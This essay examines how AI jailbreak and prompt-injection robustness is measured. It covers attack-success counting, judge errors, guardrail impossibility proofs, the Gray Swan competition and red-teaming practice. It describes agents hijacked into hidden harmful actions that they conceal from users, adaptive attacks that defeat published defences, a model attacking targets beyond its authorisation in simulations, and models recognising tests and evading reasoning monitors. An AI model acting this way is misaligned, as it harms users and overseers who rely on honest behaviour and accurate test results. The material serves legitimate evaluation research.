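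An elaborate attack can look better than it is when it gets more attempts than the baseline. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request. Their baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, got one attempt and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

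By their own standard, 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. The temperature also matters, since someone typing into a chat window usually can't change it. These are old models, so the figures don't measure how easily today's systems fail. But the flaw in the method doesn't depend on the model's age. A new attack tested with 50 attempts per goal needs a baseline that also gets 50.

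Readers often can't detect this kind of mismatch. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack in the collection achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If three attacks each achieve a different one of three goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 33%. A reader can calculate both from the log of every attempt, but can't convert one percentage into the other without it.

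### Goals that don't represent the danger

Even if two testers count attempts in the same way, their results depend on which requests they chose. Some collections of "harmful" requests contain many that a model has no reason to refuse.

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the eight models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and with as many as 94% in some categories. These rates overstate how unsafe the models were, because some of the requests were harmless. The adult-content requests, for example, included asking for tips on using dating apps and an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have violated the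 policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something. Requests like these also inflate the 0.83 for repeated plain requests, so that figure is better evidence of how the counting method affects results than of how dangerous the models are.

The health-advice company could make the same mistake by including "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" among its risky questions. A chatbot that correctly gave the limit printed on the packet would then fail that question, and one that refused to talk about medicines at all would get the best score.

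Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially unreliable. If a chatbot fails on 10% of questions about self-harm and 40% of questions about medicines, the self-harm questions may have been easier to answer safely. The two rates can be compared if both sets of questions are samples of what real users ask, because they then show how often each kind of failure happens in use. Before release, though, the company has no such sample and has to guess what users will ask.

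Even a representative list is only a sample, so results from it carry statistical uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that someone might have written. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly on the questions in a test but not across the wider population of similar questions.

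Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three sets of questions, and recommend a technique called a generalised linear mixed model. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from differences in a model's answers to the same question. For example, the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent when answering the same word problem repeatedly, but did much better on some word problems than others.

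This is useful for adversarial testing because the effect of repeated attempts depends on how failures are spread across questions. The technique needs more assumptions than a simple average but often gives more precise estimates. Keller and colleagues applied it to tests of knowledge and reasoning, where nobody is trying to make the model fail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comment on a separate NIST draft about how to run such tests. A statistical model of similar questions cannot predict what happens when an attacker looks for a question unlike any on the list.

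### What the judge gets wrong

A judge can miss a dangerous answer or flag a safe one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

Let $a$ be the true rate of success with one attempt per goal. A share $a$ of the attacks succeed, and the judge correctly counts TPR of those. The remaining share, $1-a$, fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of them. Adding the two groups gives the success rate that testers should expect to measure:

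$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Two equally safe systems can get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against both systems half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
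|---|---|---|
| True success rate, $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For System B, the calculation is $0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. A buyer would conclude that System A is considerably safer. Testing with more prompts would only make the buyer more confident in that wrong conclusion, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

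Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, a judge that followed fixed rules put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable. A judge's mistakes may also depend on the kind of attack. Gibberish added to a request can make a model ramble, and some judges count rambling as compliance. Newer judges may well be better, but a tester can only find out how much better by checking them on the systems under test.

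If testers know the error rates, they can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For System B this gives $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5$, and for System A it gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5$. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of answers from each system. The correction is unreliable when the judge is inaccurate, because TPR and FPR are then close together and a small error in either estimate changes the result a lot.

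Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, its errors are independent, and a goal counts as achieved if the judge flags any of 392 answers. A system that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 98% of goals. A tester who counts the best of many attempts should have a person check the answers the judge flags.

### When testers need a rate

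Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing success rates. Testers should define what they are measuring, ideally with a formal threat model, and make sure the quantities behind the rates are comparable. They should check that complying with each request on the list would count as a failure. They should also report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, and correct for them if they differ much.

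The first recommendation seems hardest to follow. A company can write down a success rule and pay people to check a judge, but it has little way of knowing which goals attackers will have next year. It can still state the distribution of goals it assumed, so readers can see whether a competitor assumed a different one. Standardising the experiment helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues stress that it is not enough, because even an identical set-up can give misleading results if the judge treats two systems differently.

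Their argument covers attacks made through prompts, and they note that attacks on a model's weights would need a different formal treatment. It also doesn't apply to much red teaming. Many red teams only want examples of failures, including kinds that nobody had thought of, and one confirmed example is enough to prove that a failure exists. The pharmacists who discovered the trick with the nurse's approval needed to recognise a dangerous dose, but they didn't need a distribution of goals or a validated judge. The company could fix that failure without knowing its rate, although it would need a rate to claim that its chatbot was now safer than the competitor's.

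### The proof about fixed guardrails

Better measurement can show how often a system fails under given conditions, but some rules demand that a system never produce certain outputs. According to a June 2026 NIST announcement, a mathematical proof shows that guardrails (the rules and filters meant to block harmful content) cannot guarantee this, because any finite set of them can be defeated by some adversarial prompt.

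The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Vassilev, a NIST scientist. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

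The proof begins with an idealised AI system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. A policy blocks some of these prompts. The blocked set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. A checker program accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the program can verify.

1. Choose a large number $n$. For a blocked prompt $x$, consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
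2. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever $n$ is, and writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. A million, for instance, takes 20. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits.
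5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than $n$ bits would output $x$, and the statement about $x$ would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search can never succeed. The statement is true of infinitely many prompts, and the checker can't verify it for any of them.

The theorem limits what a fixed checker can prove about the length of the shortest program that prints a blocked prompt. It does not address whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. The argument uses only prompts that the policy already blocks.

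Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The argument above also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, since there are still true statements about program length that no checker can verify, yet no prompt gets past that guardrail. The conclusion may well hold for chatbots useful enough that someone would want them, but showing this would take a further argument.

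*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a cleaner version of the same reasoning. For any fixed verifier, there is a threshold for $n$ beyond which it cannot prove that an AI system's behaviour both complies with a policy and has a shortest description longer than $n$ bits. This limit holds even under a policy that permits everything, where compliance is trivial to certify, because the description length is the part that can't be proved.

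Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The mathematics supports the argument less well here, because if the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev's practical point, that nobody could test every prompt, is stronger and does not depend on Gödel. A vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments allows $10^{500}$ prompts that are 100 words or fragments long.

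### What other impossibility results add

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more useful theorem. It calls a guard *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, which excludes a guard that blocks everything. The paper proves that if a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every output, whether the policy forbids it.

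An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do something harmful when run. Such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve in general. If a policy forbids harmful programs, a guard that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some models have no efficient filter, and it too excludes the filter that rejects everything.

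These theorems don't apply directly to health advice. To cover harmful instructions, Amer and colleagues assume that the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no patient does. Their theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length, because the set of possible answers is then finite.

The theorems also don't establish how often guardrails fail, because a guard could misjudge infinitely many outputs that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and has as small a probability as one likes of wrongly blocking a permitted output. The guard correctly sorts a finite collection of outputs that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. The theorem gives no general method for building such a guard.

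A low average error can still be expensive, because attackers don't follow the usual pattern of use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success causes at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $50 per conversation, even if the guard never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

NIST's announcement sensibly advises developers, whatever one thinks of the proof, to keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This strategy could still work because the proof does not show how to find a successful prompt, but it also does not show how much safer each update makes a system.

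### What a numerical threshold would need

Under the rule discussed earlier, a health chatbot may give a dangerous dose in no more than one in a thousand attempts by a patient of ordinary persistence. Testing this requires a success rule, such as the judgement of a pharmacist who has the patient's details, and a source of goals, perhaps a random sample of real questions about medicines. "Ordinary persistence" must also be defined as a number of messages and a number of fresh starts. If two laboratories filled in these details differently, one could pass the chatbot and the other fail it without either making a mistake.

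The judge then has to be far more accurate than in most research. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfect chatbot will on average score ten times the permitted rate. A pharmacist can correct these errors fairly cheaply by reviewing every flagged answer, because there should be few. But the pharmacist would also have to review a sample of the unflagged answers, since a judge that misses half the dangerous answers makes a chatbot look twice as safe as it is.

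The test also needs many attempts. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent attempts would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So a tester needs roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. If one attempt fails, the tester needs about 4,700. If the company ran 500 questions and every answer was safe, it could rule out only rates above about 0.6%, six times the limit. Running the same 500 questions six times would not solve the problem, because the tester would learn little about how the system answers other questions.

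No amount of sampling could show that a system met an error limit of zero, though such a limit would be simpler to write. For rules defined by the meaning or effect of an output, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, together with the assumed pattern of use and the assumed adversary. They make an exception for actions, because a monitor that sees everything an agent is about to do, and can stop it, can enforce an exact ban on specified actions. A standard could therefore require that a chatbot never send a prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval, and a company could meet that requirement exactly, even though it could not guarantee that the chatbot would never describe a dangerous dose.

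Attacks would need a separate limit, because a rate measured on ordinary patients' questions doesn't predict what happens when someone deliberately looks for failures. One option is to fix the attackers' resources, for example by requiring that a team with stated skills, access and number of queries find no jailbreak within 200 hours. This fits NIST's aim of making attacks require more resources better than a percentage does. But the results would be harder to compare across laboratories, because a better team would find more in the same time.

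Either limit would apply only to the version tested. The company might change the model, its filters or the medical leaflets the next day, or someone might publish a new kind of attack. A standard with a numerical threshold would have to state which of these events require a new test. It would also need new questions for each round, since developers can train on the old ones.

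## What experiments and attack competitions show

One standard test would make it easy for a hospital to choose between chatbots, but only if the result held up when other competent testers tried other attacks. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the ranking of models from weakest to strongest can hold up fairly well within one kind of attack. The failure rates, however, vary enormously depending on how people test.

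### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack AI agents by prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored the competition along with several developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, contributed to the method of analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

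Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent. The participant wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give no hint of it. The organisers hid the models' names from participants.

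Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 8.5% of attempts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. General ability doesn't explain the differences, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the data still show how much a result depends on how testers count.

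| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 100% | 35% |
| Saved attacks that worked when the researchers reran them | 45% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 does better on every measure, but the gap is about 17-fold for attempts and only threefold for scenarios. A hospital that fears a determined attacker, who needs just one weakness, should give more weight to the scenario results. The overall rates also depend on the mix of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen and 8.9% when it used other tools.

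The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all tries, which gives a rate of 3.2% across the competition. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for the companies' additional filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because a more skilled or better-paid group with the same information might succeed more often.

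A few participants had a large influence on the results. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Success rates against two models rose sharply around the time attacks of this general kind appeared. If that person had not taken part, some models might have looked noticeably safer.

The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even after thousands of tries. A team that planned to stop when new attempts no longer worked would still have been testing when the competition closed. Many of the later successes may not have exposed new weaknesses, because participants often reused an attack with small changes and the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

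Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Hiding the models' names stopped participants from favouring any company, and nothing in the results suggests that the scenarios favoured one. But a company would be an awkward choice to design an official test that ranks its own product.

### How far attacks transfer between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights that attacks transfer from stronger models to weaker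 ones but rarely the other way.

So a fixed list of attacks collected from weak models can't distinguish between strong ones, because they would all have failure rates close to zero. Using a fixed list can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate in the competition, but in the rerun it failed less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The collection had at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and most came from the less robust models.

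Comparisons with later models are even harder. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the saved attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust, but the saved attacks included some developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model faced a harder test.

Saved attacks are also unreliable. Many failed when retried on the same model they had worked against, and the researchers ran each attack only once per model.

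An earlier Gray Swan competition shows that a collection of attacks can be too hard to be useful for ranking agents. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and over 60,000 worked, or roughly 3%. The organisers then built a test from this data, and the paper puts the attack success rate near 100% on every agent tested. The result shows a buyer that all the agents were vulnerable but doesn't help them choose between the agents.

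### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

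For example, attacks from a static test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that give the model extra instructions or markings, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of the four attack-detecting filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

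The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Because this compares one program with many people, it doesn't show that the average participant did better than the program.

The experiment doesn't separate two causes of the jump from 1% to 95%. The adaptive attacks are tailored to the defence, and the attacker gets many rounds of feedback, whereas a fixed list of prompts is run without any. A real attacker can have both advantages, so the 95% figure is the right one for judging whether a determined attacker would get through.

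Nasr and colleagues' testing is less useful for judging how much a defence helps. They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. A defence that forces attackers to spend a day instead of a minute would get the same bad score as one that doesn't slow them at all, even though NIST recommends increasing the effort an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

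They also warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because there was no common procedure and they tested each defence more or less as its inventors had. The study does establish that a low failure rate on a static test set is weak evidence of safety. A static set can still work as a minimum that every system should meet, because a high failure rate is strong evidence of danger.

### HarmBench and what replaced it

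HarmBench, the test set with its own judge, was an early attempt, in 2024, to let researchers compare attacks and defences on equal terms. Nasr and colleagues still used it in 2025, when one of their adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench's goals against a defence called Circuit Breakers. The list of goals had therefore kept some of its value, since a request for help with a weapon is as harmful as it was in 2024, whereas lists of particular attacks go out of date much faster.

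No single test has taken its place. Researchers who study agents have built separate test sets, such as AgentDojo for prompt injection. Developers increasingly write their own. In December 2025 OpenAI explained that its models had come close to the best possible scores on its earlier standard tests, so it had introduced new ones based on difficult conversations with real users. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

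Tests based on one company's users are more realistic, but outsiders can't easily repeat them and have to rely on the company's description, which sometimes lacks detail. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), complained that the card for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. They also said it is common in the industry to rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores.

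To keep its tests from going out of date, Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a new public contest to attack agents set up the way companies deploy them. These rounds come closest to a shared successor to HarmBench, but they cover only prompt injection.

### Judges that disagree or can be fooled

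The Gray Swan results also depend heavily on how attacks were judged. A simple program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based that mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not test it on the new data.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its answer also satisfied the second judge. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share was only 24%. Counting harmful actions alone would therefore roughly double Gemini's failure rate and quadruple Claude's, which would halve the ratio between them. Both ways of counting are valid, because a user whose agent admits deleting a file has still lost the file but can react quickly.

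An attack program rewarded according to an automated judge's verdicts may also learn to elicit answers that the judge labels harmful but that are useless to a criminal. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges, including the kind used in HarmBench, have this weakness, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The problem would get worse if a standard prescribed one judge, because developers could train their models to satisfy that judge.

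### Two tests that reversed the order

In September 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI tested whether the same OpenAI models would overstep their limits, and reached opposite conclusions about which was worse. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

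The tests measured related but different things. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a second solution in the surrounding test software, where the models weren't supposed to look. UK AISI used Petri, the tool in which one model creates a situation for another, to simulate complete cybersecurity tests and looked for attacks on targets outside the exercise. A model could easily learn to leave a planted solution alone and still attack an outside target, so either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the change from one model to the next.

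*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, offers another explanation for the 0%, which is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed the trap. In about half of the cases, the model's written reasoning considered how the test would be graded. OpenAI revised its system card six days after publication and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

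Results can also change within days because the system changes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one model with different safeguards. Versions with full safeguards always refused requests for help in evading screening, but an early version with the separate biological filters off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. The perfect score is weaker evidence than the original failure, because OpenAI had learned about the problem from the same test.

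National institutes also test AI systems together. NIST has announced several joint tests by the US and UK institutes, including one conducted before a model's release. Joint tests can show how much results vary between laboratories if each institute tests the system separately before they compare scores.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise the model, rather than about the task itself. Testers can see this in the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

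Evaluation awareness has already made some tests unusable. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often written that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The set consisted of many variants of just three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test when it did not say so. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 (Ivanov, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

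In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may hide a decline in alignment, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He also thinks it safe to assume that later Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course, but an increase between two models is far from enough to show that.

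A model may recognise a test without behaving differently as a result. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to vary how much the situation seems like a test while keeping the task the same. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects to be graded, or it might attack a simulated target because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt. The second possibility is a reason for some caution about the UK AISI result as well.

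This matters less for ordinary jailbreaks. If a chatbot gives a tester usable instructions for a weapon, the instructions are dangerous whether or not the chatbot recognised the test. Refusals are harder to interpret, because the chatbot might refuse more often when a question looks like a test. A published standard test would be especially easy to recognise, since later models' training data would include its questions and descriptions of it.

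### Whether a fixed standard would help or mislead

This variation supports the case for standards, because a company can now report either 3.2% or 12.8% for the same set of attacks, or leave out the number of questions. It also supports the opposite conclusion, that a fixed standard would soon mislead people. Some defences would have met a rule requiring them to stop 95% of the attacks on a 2024 list, yet Nasr and colleagues then broke them almost every time.

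Disagreements over what counts as an attempt or a success come from missing definitions, and a standard could settle them without quickly becoming outdated. The failures of static tests come from reusing old attacks. So it makes most sense to standardise the rules for counting and reporting, and to keep changing the attacks.

The recurring Gray Swan competition works somewhat like this, but changing the attacks makes it hard to compare rounds. If a model's attack success rate is 2% in April and its successor's is 1% in August, the successor may be safer, or the August participants may have been less skilled. Organisers could include a few older models in every round. If their rates also halved, the August attacks were probably weaker. But developers would have to pay to keep those models available and unchanged, and they may not want to.

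Someone also has to decide who may see the attacks. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the complete data to UK AISI and CAISI. It published only 95 attacks, all of which targeted Qwen and none of which worked on the closed models. Withholding the rest keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but it also means independent researchers can't fully check the results.

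OpenAI and UK AISI were testing for different kinds of misbehaviour, so better rules for counting would not have resolved their disagreement. A standard could require several tests and a separate result for each, but averaging the results would hide the differences that a buyer needs to know about. Repeated adaptive testing is also expensive. OpenAI can pay for it, but the health-advice company probably can't hire hundreds of attackers every time it edits a leaflet. It could run a shared static test set after each small change and save adaptive testing for major ones.

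## What studies of testing in practice show

The health-advice company spent a week on red teaming before it released its chatbot. Whether that was unusually little depends on what other companies do, and outsiders can see only part of that. The evidence comes from a few interview studies, accounts of public exercises, and the documents that developers choose to publish.

### What companies mean by red teaming

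Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made the first full case that red-teaming had no agreed scope or criteria in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They gathered public reports on six exercises and classified 104 research papers. The exercises were Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of its model Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the public exercise at DEF CON in 2023.

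Some of the organisations tested once, while others used each round to decide what to examine next. Their goals ranged from finding specific national security risks to finding anything "harmful". In 20 of the papers people tested by hand, in 42 they had help from AI, 14 used a search algorithm, and 28 targeted one part of a system, such as its training data or its handling of rare languages.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that an output was harmful. Sixty-nine papers dealt with harms that are open to dispute, such as hate speech, which has many definitions. Only 19 dealt with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. People writing a standard could agree on a pass mark for leaked data much more easily than on one for offensive remarks. Feffer and colleagues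 conclude that researchers spend too much effort on the disputed harms. This seems only partly right, because Feffer and colleagues class instructions for building a bomb as a disputed harm, and a harm can be serious even if it is hard to define.

The review argues that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Yet in all six exercises, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. So the complaint is much more about what companies and regulators claim for red teaming than about whether it finds anything. The review proposes a list of questions for testers to answer instead of a fixed procedure. These include how much risk is acceptable, whether anyone could repeat the exercise, and who has to fix the problems it finds.

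Practitioners also disagree over definitions. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had organised or taken part in red teaming, and observed three public events. One security specialist said others in the field get annoyed when people call tests for fairness or transparency red teaming. Another said that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking they should have done anyway, and that a red team is for problems nobody has considered. Others were happy to leave the definition open while people experimented. Until the definition is settled, a buyer learns very little from a company's claim that it "red-teamed" its product.

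### Who does the testing

Testers in the six exercises in the 2024 review had very different amounts of time. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of ongoing red teaming before release. The experts also had fewer restrictions, and some could use versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

A public exercise at the DEF CON conference shows how a short session affects the findings. In August 2023, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI invited visitors to attack models from eight major developers. Participants looked for 21 kinds of failure, including factual errors and bias, and scored points as in a hacking contest. The organisers later published a set of the conversations that had produced harmful content. According to Feffer and colleagues, each visitor could complete only one task,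 and crowds of testers generally chose harms that were quick to produce. The DEF CON participants had little reason to try anything difficult, because they had less than an hour and were trying to improve their scores.

Later public exercises tried to get both breadth and skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, all from late 2024. The first, run with NIST, was open online to any adult living in the United States, and 457 enrolled. They attacked three language models set up as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide, trying to get harmful advice about food, false travel information and spoilers. For the second, the organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to a security conference, where they attacked office software from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide. The third, run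 with the Singapore government, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

Picking the best performers from a large pool is a sensible way to deal with unskilled crowds, but the resulting team no longer represents the public. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises could help smaller companies, which often trust that the model they build on is already safe and may not be able to test it themselves. The health-advice company is one of these. But their short paper gives no figures for what the participants found, so it doesn't show that a public exercise would find more than the company's own five employees.

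*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study from China, gives a much less flattering account of company red teams. It draws on interviews with 17 people who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company testers, contractors, product managers and academics. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. More than half of those interviewed had under a year's experience. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

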